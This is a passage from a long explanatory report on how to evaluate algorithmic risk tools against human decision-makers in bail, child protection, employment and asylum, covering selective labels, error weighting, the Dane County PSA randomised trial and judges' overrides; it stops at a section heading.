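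Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, use priority weights of this kind to reanalyse five randomised trials, including trials of smaller classes in Tennessee, grants to very poor households in India and acupuncture for headaches. In most of the trials, people in greater need seemed to benefit more, but the relationship was weak and uncertain. Sharma and Wilder then gave their model part of the outcome data in advance, to imitate an institution that could predict benefit very well. With this information, choosing people by benefit clearly beat choosing them by need. Choosing by need would usually have done better only if a policymaker gave someone at the 75th percentile of need at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th.

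Institutions can't see outcomes in advance, and most of the advantage of choosing by benefit disappeared when only the information actually available was used. Only the class-size trial gave clear evidence in favour of choosing by benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, and adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put need first. An office can therefore defend a ranking by need, as long as it doesn't present the ranking as an estimate of who will benefit.

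Success rates don't measure how much people need a program or benefit from it. According to *Priority to unemployed immigrants?* (2019), the Flemish employment service evaluated caseworkers by targets such as having 70% of participants in work within six months of finishing their training. A caseworker can reach that target by choosing people who would have found work anyway. Someone with a 90% chance of finding a job with or without training raises the caseworker's success rate but gains nothing from the training. The Flemish caseworkers' choices produced about the same average benefit as random assignment would have.

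*Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2017) reports a similar result for a job-search programme that, on average, kept people out of work for longer. Participants lost about 25 days of employment in the first six months, and would have lost about 24 if the places had gone to people at random. Jobseekers whom caseworkers rated least employable were more likely to benefit, so giving them priority would probably have improved the results.

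### The cost of each kind of mistake

Suppose that 1,000 reports of maltreatment include 100 children in real danger. A caseworker who decides alone misses 20 of these children and investigates 200 families needlessly. A tool would miss 40 of the children and lead to 100 needless investigations. The table gives a needless investigation a weight of 1 and a missed child a weight of 1, 3 or 10.

| | Children missed | Needless investigations | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if it counts as 3 | Cost if it counts as 10 |
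|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 20 | 200 | 220 | 260 | 400 |
| Tool | 40 | 100 | 140 | 220 | 500 |

The tool makes far fewer mistakes in total, but the caseworker does better if missing a child is ten times as bad as troubling a family for nothing. The two tie when it is 5 times as bad, with a weighted error total of 300 each, and the tool does better below that. Reporting plain accuracy also involves a choice of ratio, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. An agency whose staff can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it is well above 5, which is enough to favor the caseworker.

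The ranking can reverse only because the caseworker selects 280 families for investigation and the tool selects 160. If they selected the same number, whichever missed fewer children would also select fewer families unnecessarily, and would do better however the two errors were weighted. The evaluator should therefore check whether an apparent difference in skill is a difference in how readily each selects families.

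### Decisions that no later outcome settles

Courts can observe whether a released defendant appears, but no later event can show whether five years was the right sentence. Admissions decisions have the same problem. Lee and colleagues point out that a university assembles a class to meet several competing goals, so there is no objectively correct answer about one applicant. Asylum is a little different because whether someone would face persecution at home is a question of fact, but the authorities may never learn the answer, particularly about people they allow to stay.

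One substitute for an outcome is blind re-review, in which a second official decides the same file without knowing the first decision or the tool's recommendation. If she has the same training and the same half-hour to review the file, her agreement with the first official measures only consistency. Her agreement is evidence that the first decision was good if she has some advantage, such as a full day for the file, advice from an expert on the country, or documents that arrived later.

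Better-informed reviewers still make mistakes, which make a tool's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a tool raises asylum officers' accuracy from 75% to 80%. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent of the officers', agreement between the two groups rises from 70% to 74%. If reviewers are right only 60% of the time, agreement rises only from 55% to 56%, an increase a small study would miss. And if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the tool, agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

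Reversals on appeal are a poor measure of quality, although they are easier to study because courts already record them. Applicants appeal against refusals and not against grants, so most wrongful grants never come to light. Whether applicants appeal may also depend on whether they can find a lawyer. An office could reduce its reversals by granting more claims, whatever their merits. A change in the law can also make reversals less likely without improving decisions, as when the US Supreme Court made sentences outside the federal guidelines harder to overturn in 2007.

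Checking the stated reasons for a decision can expose definite errors even if nobody knows the right decision. A reviewer can see that a judge miscounted a defendant's convictions, or that caseworkers dismissed a score because of criminal records the tool never used, as happened in Douglas County. The Swedish agency makes caseworkers give a reason for certain deviations from the tool, and Rambjer had 3,161 of these reasons, 86% of them in free text. An evaluator can test some of them. For example, if caseworkers write that certain jobseekers are likely to find work on their own, the evaluator can follow those jobseekers and count how many do.

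A professional may decide by instinct and think of a respectable reason afterwards. Language models make this problem worse because they can write fluent reasons for either decision. A reviewer should check the facts in a drafted ruling and give little credit for how well it reads.

An evaluator can test whether irrelevant inputs affect decisions without knowing the right answer, for example by giving judges paired files that differ only in the defendant's neighbourhood. The admissions experiment was one such test, because the right decision about an applicant can't depend on which of two similarly accurate models produced the score. An evaluator could also vary the order of the files or the applicant's name. These tests can reveal arbitrary decisions, but they can't show that the rest are good, because an office that refused everyone would pass them all.

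In asylum cases, blind re-review by people with more time and evidence probably comes closest to measuring quality, because the additional evidence helps them establish the facts. Re-review helps less in sentencing and admissions, where two people who know all the facts may still disagree about the purpose of the decision.

### When experts set the standard

An institution may ask a panel of experts to decide a set of test cases and treat the majority's answer as correct. This can make consistency the measure of quality again. If the panelists are experienced officers from the same institution, they will tend to decide as officers there usually do, so a tool trained on past decisions will match them well. If the university in the admissions experiment tested its models against a panel of its own officers, a high score would mostly show that the models had learned the office's habits.

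Leaving out cases on which the panel splits makes the problem worse, because the remaining cases are the easy ones. A better panel includes people from outside the institution. Its members decide each case separately, before any discussion and without seeing the tool's output. The institution also reports how they split, because a professional who agrees with the minority in a three-to-two split has not clearly made an error.

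De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement among experts more cautiously, to fill gaps in a recorded outcome. They train a model to predict what call workers decided in past cases, and select the cases where it predicts the decision with at least 95% probability. That doesn't establish that workers agree, because only one worker handles each call. If night calls differ from daytime ones, for example, the model may have learned the habits of one night worker. The researchers therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more, and exclude cases where the prediction depends heavily on one or a few workers. The tool then learns from the workers' decisions in the remaining cases and from the recorded outcome in all the others. An agency can also use this method in one direction only, for example by having the tool learn from the calls that workers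 consistently investigate but not from those they consistently dismiss.

They tested the method on emergency-department records with 20 simulated experts, because a simulation let them define who really needed priority. They counted patients as needing it if they were later admitted to hospital, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the recorded label covered only admission. A model trained on that label ranked a random patient who needed priority above a random patient who didn't about 80% of the time. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised this to 86%, even when the experts did worse than chance on some of the other patients.

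The method depends on experts being right when they agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot be tested using records of decisions. When every simulated expert turned away all women, the tool learned the bias and its score fell to 60%. When the experts wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, it still scored 81%, because their decisions were too varied for the method to treat as consistent. Requiring consistency therefore protects the tool from a common bias but not from a universal one. This is a serious weakness, since people in an institution are least likely to notice a bias that they all share.

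De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an agency look for warning signs by comparing the shares of men and women that the tool selects with and without the experts' decisions. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between the sexes shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other tests of bias. A shift doesn't prove bias, because correcting a bad label can also change who gets selected, but someone who knows the field should be able to explain it.

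### Recht's argument about averages

Most of these standards judge professionals by their average performance over many cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that scoring by averages over recorded outcomes makes statistical rules win almost by definition. He calls Paul Meehl's comparisons of clinicians with formulas "a rigged game". In these comparisons, each question has a few possible answers, the clinician and the formula get the same machine-readable data, and the one with the better average wins.

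Recht's proof puts everyone with the same recorded data into one group. Let q be the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, such as a new crime. Suppose each member receives the prediction p, which scores S(p, 1) if the outcome occurs and S(p, 0) if it doesn't. The group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

This formula retains nothing about any individual. Once the evaluator has chosen S, the best prediction depends only on q, which an actuary can estimate by counting past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

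In Burgess's parole data, for example, 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five favourable factors committed another crime. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, with 1 for a new crime and 0 for none, so lower is better. If every man must get the same prediction, the best is 76%, which gives an average score of 0.18. A psychiatrist who declared all 25 certain to reoffend would average 0.24. To score below 0.18, he would need to know something besides their number of favourable factors that helped him distinguish the men who reoffended from those who didn't.

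Results from real comparisons fit the argument. In a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht cites, 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. Recht accepts that formulas are useful for narrow questions of this kind, but he is concerned about what the scoring leaves out. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that nobody records, and the person affected by a decision cares more about his own case than about the average. An institution that looks only at average recorded outcomes may remove discretion that was doing some good.

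The best reply is that judging by averages doesn't guarantee that the tool wins. Recht's proof shows that nobody limited to the recorded data can beat the best rule based on those data, but a professional with private information isn't limited to them. In Meehl's example, an actuarial table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but the clinician knows that he has a broken leg. If she often notices such things, she will have a better average than the table. Otherwise, her feeling that a case is special deserves little weight. Meehl advised counting how often clinicians are right when they have that feeling. The tool can also do worse than a professional who uses the same data, because it has to estimate q from past cases and the population may have changed since.

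Insisting that every case is unique doesn't help the professional either. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection in 1952 by arguing that if each patient were unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment, because they too rely on what happened to earlier patients. Caring about individuals is also a reason to care about averages, because each wrong decision counted in an average affected a person.

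But the reply doesn't cover outcomes that nobody records. If a judge's decision keeps a defendant's children out of care, an evaluation that counts only new crimes will miss that benefit. The institution can partly fix this by recording more of the outcomes it cares about. Even then, as *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out about medicine, the fact that formulas predict better than doctors doesn't by itself show that patients would do better if doctors had to follow guidelines.

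## Measuring quality when outcomes are known for only some cases

A court can check whether the defendants it released on bail committed new crimes, but it never learns what the defendants it jailed would have done. Banks have the same problem with applicants they refuse, and universities with students they reject. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision itself determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term.

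Judges jail the people they think are dangerous, so released defendants are a poor guide to how jailed ones would have behaved if released. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the cases with missing outcomes would still differ from the rest.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 140 commit a crime. A tool would also release 700, including 600 whom the judge released and 100 whom the judge jailed. Of those 600, 90 commit a crime. The tool's supplier announces that only 15% of the defendants the tool would release committed a crime (90 of 600), compared with 20% for the judge.

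The supplier has left out the 100 people the judge jailed. If 50 of them would have offended, the tool's total is 140, the same as the judge's. Based on the records, its total could be anywhere from 90 to 190, so the tool could be much better or much worse than the judge.

The supplier could fill the gap by assuming that those 100 people would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. At a rate of 15%, the tool's total would be 105, a quarter below the judge's. But the judge may have jailed them because of information missing from the tool's data, such as a threat to a witness. If she was right about most of them, this assumption counts her good decisions as mistakes.

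Counting new arrests among all defendants, including those who didn't get unconditional release, can also mislead. *Triage Score* reports figures for Utah judges who had not seen the PSA's output. Among defendants for whom the tool would have recommended release without bail, 9.8% had a new arrest within two years when the judge agreed, and 14.0% did when the judge demanded cash bail. Demanding bail can itself affect new arrests, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the judges had spotted riskier people. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, where they can't commit new crimes outside, so the 14.0% may understate the group's risk. If some lost their jobs because they were jailed and were pushed towards crime as a result, it may overstate it.

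### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

In a court with several judges, an evaluator can recover some of the missing outcomes, because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed. Suppose a rota gives two judges similar caseloads. For every 1,000 defendants, the lenient judge releases 800, of whom 176 offend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 140 offend. The evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 800, whose outcomes are all known because they were all released, and removes the 100 with the highest scores from the tool, as if they had been jailed. If 60 of those 100 offended, 116 offenders remain among the other 700, compared with 140 among the 700 the strict judge released.

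Lakkaraju and colleagues call this procedure contraction. It compares the professional and the tool when both release the same share of people. If the rates differed, whichever released fewer people would tend to look better at preventing crime.

The comparison depends on the two caseloads being alike. If the strict judge works nights and sees more serious cases, some of the difference of 24 offenders comes from the cases. It also tests a combination of judge and tool, because the lenient judge has already jailed 200 people, perhaps using private information, before the tool makes its choices. And it can't show what would happen if the tool released more people than the most lenient judge does. (Some researchers extrapolate across judges to estimate that.)

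The strict judge may also have aims that the evaluator hasn't counted. If she jails some people to protect a particular victim, a tool that accounts only for the number of offenders will score better on that measure without necessarily making better decisions. New York is convenient to study because its bail law, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, focuses only on the risk that a defendant will miss court.

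*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimates that an algorithm could cut New York City's jail population by 42% without increasing crime. This estimate needs stronger assumptions than the comparison between judges. The algorithm would release many people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. The objection about private information therefore applies more strongly to this estimate.

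### Testing whether judges misjudge risk

A judge who jails more people than her colleagues may be bad at predicting crime, or she may be less willing to tolerate it. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2021) develops a test that can sometimes distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose a judge estimates each defendant's risk of missing court, releases those below some cut-off and jails the rest. She uses the same cut-off for people with good and bad attendance records. We don't know the cut-off or her private information. But if her estimates are right on average, the people she releases from one group can't be riskier, on average, than the people she jails from the other, because everyone she releases has an estimated risk below the cut-off and everyone she jails has one above it.

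Out of every 100 people with clean attendance records, a strict judge jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 8 miss court. A more lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 95 out of every 100 such people, and 12 miss court. If the judges released all 100, between 12 and 17 would miss court, depending on the 5 whom even the lenient judge jails. Subtracting the strict judge's 8 leaves between 4 and 9 of the 20 people she jails, so at most 45% of them would miss court if released. By comparison, half of the people with bad attendance records whom she releases miss court.

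So the judge jails people with an average risk of 45% or less and releases others with an average risk of 50%, which no single cut-off can produce. She could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people by jailing some of the people with bad records in place of some she jails now.

The conclusion holds only if she uses the same cut-off for both groups. If she is deliberately more lenient with people who have bad attendance records, perhaps because many of them are homeless and never received the court's letters, the same numbers may reflect her values rather than a mistake. Rambachan applied the test to New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges there made systematic prediction mistakes. A tool could help correct these mistakes, though judges who misread the evidence might also misread the tool's recommendations.

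### Using an outcome recorded for everyone

Evaluators can avoid the problem if someone records an outcome for every case, whatever the professional decided. Grimon and Mills used hospital records this way in their child-protection experiment. They randomised whether workers had a tool's output when deciding which reports to investigate, then compared maltreatment-related hospitalisations between the two groups of children. This meant they didn't have to guess what would have happened to any particular child.

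Serious harm is rare, so such experiments have to be large. If 2% of children would be hospitalized without the tool and the tool cut that to 1.5%, an evaluator would need about 10,800 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

The decision may also affect whether the outcome gets recorded. A caseworker who visits a home may notice an untreated fracture and take the child to hospital, so better decisions could raise hospitalisations at first. Later reports of maltreatment, an outcome in the Northampton County trial, have a similar weakness because professionals may watch a family more closely after an investigation.

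Fewer injuries would also not prove that the tool had made workers more accurate. An agency could reduce injuries by investigating every family, so the evaluator has to report the number of investigations as well. The problem is worse in bail. A court can record new arrests for every defendant, but a judge could bring the number close to zero by jailing everyone until trial.

### How randomisation removes the unknown number

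Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that an evaluator who randomises which cases display the tool's output can measure the change in the number of wrong decisions, even though nobody can count the wrong decisions. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or jails someone who would not have offended if released. The misclassification rate is the share of decisions that are wrong.

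Let N be the number of people in every 1,000 who would not offend if released. Nobody knows N, but the judge either releases or jails each of these people. The number she jails needlessly is therefore N minus the number of released people who don't offend, which the court can count. Adding the other kind of mistake gives

wrong decisions = released offenders + N − released non-offenders

Random assignment makes N the same, on average, with and without the tool. When we subtract one total from the other, N cancels:

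change in wrong decisions = change in released offenders − change in released non-offenders

Here is an example with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 570 | +10 |
| Jailed | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| Wrong decisions | N − 420 | N − 420 | 0 |

With the tool, the judge releases 20 more people. Ten more released people offend, which adds 10 mistakes. Ten more don't, which means 10 fewer people are jailed needlessly, so the total number of mistakes stays the same.

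The level remains unknown. In the group with the tool, 570 released people didn't offend and 150 did, so N must lie between 570 and 850. The judge could be wrong in as few as 15% of cases or as many as 43%, but the tool has made no difference to that figure. (Anyone following the proof in the published version should know that one line has the sign of the change in needless bail reversed. The theorem itself is correct.)

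An institution that thinks one mistake is worse than the other can weight the two changes differently. If releasing an offender counts double, the example becomes 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, and the tool does harm.

The proof also assumes that displaying the output can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that displaying it in one case doesn't affect decisions in others.

### The Wisconsin bail trial

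*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes how researchers used this method in Dane County to test the PSA, the same point score that New Jersey uses. A court employee numbered new cases in sequence, and staff calculated the scores for all of them. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. If it was odd, the judge received none of this. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate the numbering. In every case the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family, so the judge could have had a lot of private information.

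The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court. The decision was wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then offended.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their analysis in the journal *PNAS* in September 2025, but it uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The next table combines their two comparisons of the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations.

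| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which removed almost a fifth of the disagreements. (The 70% that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give for this trial matches the agreement rate with the recommendation hidden.) The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the tool changed who got them without changing the number given.

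The tool had a similar effect on agreement in Dane County, where it was harsher than the judge, and in Utah, where it was more lenient than the judges. In the Utah trial, which covers 9,855 cases in four counties, the shares in *Triage Score* imply that agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. Most of the increase came from judges releasing more people without bail.

The table below applies the formula to check whether the Wisconsin judge's decisions improved. The counts are from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and are based on a slightly earlier version of the data. In each pair, the first number is the count with the recommendation hidden and the second is the count with it shown.

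| Outcome | Signature bond, offended | Signature bond, did not offend | Change in misclassification, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new crime | 211, 202 | 494, 503 | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |
| Missed court | 218, 221 | 487, 484 | +0.8 (−6.6 to +8.1) |
| New violent crime | 36, 44 | 669, 661 | +2.0 (−3.0 to +7.0) |

All three changes are small and could easily be due to chance. When Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' recorded characteristics, they again found no statistically significant change in any outcome.

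*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* suggests that the tool may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, and these effects could cancel out in the average. The evidence of leniency towards women is weak because almost all the difference comes from 154 non-white women. The judge demanded cash bail from 17 of 81 (21%) when the recommendation was hidden and from 6 of 73 (8%) when it was shown. The rate for white women was about 21% in both groups.

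The trial probably didn't fully meet the assumption that the display affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the prosecution and defence lawyers could also see the output. A defence lawyer who saw a high score for missing court might have reminded her client of the court date more often. That would have made the judge's decisions look more accurate than they were in cases where the display was provided, although it seems unlikely to have changed the results much.

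### What the tool would have done alone

The PSA never made decisions on its own, but its recommendation was recorded for every case, so researchers can put bounds on how well it would have performed alone.

In 943 cases, the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation. In 195 of them, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the court's records show which choice was right. In another 89, the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash bail, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. In the rest, the judge's decision matched the recommendation, so both were right or both were wrong.

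The published tables don't show how many of the 195 offended, so suppose it was 40%, or 78 people. Following the tool would have corrected those 78 mistakes and created 117 needless demands for bail. For the other 89 defendants, it would have removed 89 needless demands if all of them would have behaved well, or added 89 mistakes if all of them would have offended. The total number of mistakes, including needless demands, could therefore fall by as many as 50 or rise by as many as 128, and we could not tell which from the data. But needless demands for bail would rise by at least 28 (117 − 89), whatever the 89 would have done.

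The cases in which the judge saw the recommendation help narrow these limits. The tool gives the same recommendation whether or not anyone sees it, and only 70 defendants in that group are in the unknown category.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced clearly more needless bail than the judge did, but no clear difference in how many offenders it would have released. For new crimes, they could conclude that the judge did better overall only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA did not clearly do better at any ratio.

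The claim that the tool's decisions are "less accurate" than the judge's is therefore too strong for new crimes, because accuracy gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, and that ratio of 1 is in the inconclusive range. For violent crimes the threshold was only 0.35, so the judge is more accurate. But only about 5% of defendants committed a violent offence, so this measure counts nearly every demand for bail as a mistake and almost always favours whoever demands bail less often.

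The same calculation works for any system that can produce a recommendation for each old case. The researchers tried it with Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024. They gave it the same facts as the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too produced more needless bail than the judge, both overall and separately for men, women, white and non-white defendants. This is weak evidence about today's language models, because Llama 3 is far behind them and didn't receive the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said. A language model should be able to use that information, unlike a point score. Ben-Michael and colleagues have published their data and code, so repeating the test with a newer model should take little work, at least for the recorded facts.

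They also found that the best rule was to show judges the PSA's output only when the tool flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were fairly high, but this would reduce misclassification by only about 1 percentage point.

### How large an improvement the trial could detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study has 80% power at the usual 5% significance level when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. The Wisconsin trial's standard error for agreement was 2.0 points, so it had about an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5.6 points and a better chance of detecting a larger one.

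The standard error for misclassification is much larger: 3.7 points, calculated from the counts for new crimes with about 945 cases in each group. The formula adds 1 for each released offender and subtracts 1 for each released non-offender, so individual cases vary more than when each counts only as agreement or disagreement. The trial therefore had 80% power to detect only changes of about 10.4 points or more.

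An improvement that large was never likely. If showing the recommendation only ever moved decisions towards it, 5.6 in every 100 decisions changed. Even if every one of those changes had corrected a mistake, misclassification would have fallen by only 5.6 points, and the trial would have had about a one in three chance of detecting it. (Some decisions probably moved away from the recommendation, so the possible improvement was a little larger.)

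In practice, some changes would be for the worse. If three quarters of the changed decisions were corrections and one quarter were new mistakes, misclassification would fall by 2.8 percentage points. Detecting that fall would take about 13,000 cases in each group. If 55% were corrections and 45% were new mistakes, the fall would be smaller, and detecting it would take more than 300,000 cases in each group.

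Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates "relatively precise". Adjusting for defendants' characteristics usually improves precision, but it would have to cut the standard error almost in half to give the trial a good chance of detecting even the 5.6-point improvement. The null result is good evidence against a large effect in either direction, but the tool could still have corrected most of the decisions it changed or made most of them worse.

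A court could learn more from the same number of hearings by having judges write down a provisional decision first and then, only in cases where the tool disagrees, randomising whether they see its recommendation. In Dane County the tool disagreed in about 30% of cases. Showing the recommendation in the other 70% would probably change few decisions, and those cases add a lot of random variation to the results. Leaving them out would raise the chance of detecting the 5.6-point improvement from about one in three to nearly four in five. However, writing down a first decision may make judges less willing to change it.

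### The final data, and bail that prevents nothing

Griffin and colleagues' summary covers the full trial, with two years of follow-up. The recommendations again changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the tool's output, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Outcomes hardly changed. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, and the tool had no statistically significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

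The summary compares these outcomes directly and doesn't estimate misclassification. If the interim data were about 40% of the total, the full trial enrolled roughly 4,700 cases, which would reduce the standard error for misclassification to about 2.3 points. The trial would then have 80% power to detect a change of about 6.6 points, which is still larger than the 5.6-point improvement.

Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses to explain the lack of any effect on outcomes. The first is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that cash bail itself hardly changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail.

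If the second explanation is right, misclassification is a flawed measure of quality. Suppose 28 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, and cash bail would stop 5 of those 28. A judge who demanded cash from only those 28 would misclassify no one, but 23 of her demands would not prevent a crime. A tool that helped her identify all 28 would look excellent by this measure but do little for public safety.

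*Triage Score*, by some of the same researchers, tries to handle this by considering how each defendant would behave under both decisions. It separates defendants into four groups: those whom bail would stop from offending, those who would offend either way, those who would behave well either way, and those who would offend only because of the bail. An institution can then credit a bail decision for preventing a crime, but not for correctly predicting one it couldn't prevent.

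This requires a stronger assumption than randomising the display does. The researchers have to assume that, among cases with the same information on file, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the defendant would behave. That would be implausible in most courts, but Utah judges make this first bail decision from paper files, with no hearing and no lawyers, and the researchers obtained the files. They used a language model to turn the police officers' written accounts into data they could adjust for. The assumption would still fail if a judge recognised a defendant's name and remembered something relevant about him.

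The Wisconsin results may also depend on how the trial assigned cases and how long it ran. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate other judges and other ways of assigning cases, since judges may differ in how they respond to a tool. Selective labels limit this approach too, because the simulations can assess whether a decision was correct only for people whom the real judge released. With experience, a judge might also learn when to trust a tool, or stop reading the printout, and a single average over the whole period would hide either change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) records whether randomised trials took explicit steps to measure how effects change as people use a tool repeatedly.

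Dane County adopted the tool before anyone knew the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from 3 January 2020 the county would produce a PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. Griffin and colleagues' final summary is dated four years later. By then the county could no longer enlarge the trial to look for a smaller improvement, because it no longer withheld the recommendation from anyone.

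## Judging whether overrides improve decisions

A court that shows every judge the recommendation can still examine the cases where judges override it and ask whether following it would have been better. People who work with these tools often have firm opinions about this before they have any evidence.

### Two readings of an override

People who trust professionals think overrides reflect information that the tool lacks. The tool uses a few recorded facts, while a caseworker may know that a violent boyfriend moved out last week. She follows the recommendation in ordinary cases and overrides it in the few where she knows something important that the tool's data leave out. On this view, overrides are the main reason to have a person in the process, and an institution that discourages them wastes information it has paid for.

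People who trust the tools think overrides add error. The tool uses facts that predicted outcomes in thousands of earlier cases and gives them the same weight every time. In their view, professionals override it because of something vivid, such as a defendant's manner or a murder in last week's news, and the institution bought the tool to reduce those influences. They can accept that professionals know things the tool doesn't, but they doubt that professionals can tell which of those things predict outcomes.

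Some overrides reflect a judge's values rather than her estimate of risk. A judge may accept the tool's risk estimate for every defendant but give more weight to the harm of jail than the officials who chose the cut-off did. She will override many recommendations to detain without claiming to predict risk better than the tool.

### Why an override rate can't settle it

The same override rate can make decisions better or worse. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, each with two possible decisions, and a professional overrides it in 20. If all 20 overrides correct a mistake, she is right in 90 cases. If she picks the 20 at random, about 6 correct a mistake and 14 create one, so she is right in about 62. If every override replaces a right answer with a wrong one, she is right in 50.

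Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. This is hard to achieve when the tool is right 70% of the time, because only 30% of randomly chosen overrides would be right. A professional can therefore choose overrides much better than chance and still make decisions worse by overriding too often.

Changes in the override rate also don't show whether decisions improved. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges up for re-election followed many more of the recommendations to detain, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

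### Comparing each bail judge with the tool

The same three researchers made the most thorough attempt to separate the two readings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main conclusions as the published abstract.

The tool was a point-based system that the city had developed using data on its own defendants. It scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for new arrests led the tool to recommend detention, which it did in about 16% of the 37,855 cases. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. Judges rotated through bail hearing shifts, so those working the same kind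 of shift had similar caseloads.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or are arrested before their case ends. Angelova and colleagues compare her with a version of the tool that releases the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. If she had overridden recommendations only because she wanted to release more or fewer people, she would also have released people in order of their scores. She and the tool would then have released the same people and had the same misconduct rate. The two rates can differ only if she ranks defendants differently.

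Judges jailed some of the people in the tool's 80%, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem again, and quasi-random assignment offers a way around it. All the judges see similar samples of this low-scoring group, but some release a larger share of it than others. Suppose 12% of those released misbehave when judges release 80% of the group, and 13% misbehave when judges release 90%. Extending a straight line through those two points gives an estimated rate of 14% for the tool, which would release the whole group. The judge in the example, at 16%, did 2 points worse.

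The researchers repeat the calculation for a series of score cut-offs, which cover release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and connect the results so they can compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate. Finally, because a judge with a few hundred cases may look good or bad by chance, they estimate what share of judges truly do worse than the tool. They don't claim to grade each judge reliably.

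They also compare the judges with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants at random. Defendants released by lottery would misbehave at the average rate for all defendants, however many were released. Drawing the line through all cases puts that average at 14.7%.

The comparison concerns judges who have the tool's advice and may depart from it. It doesn't show how they would decide without it.

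### What the bail study found

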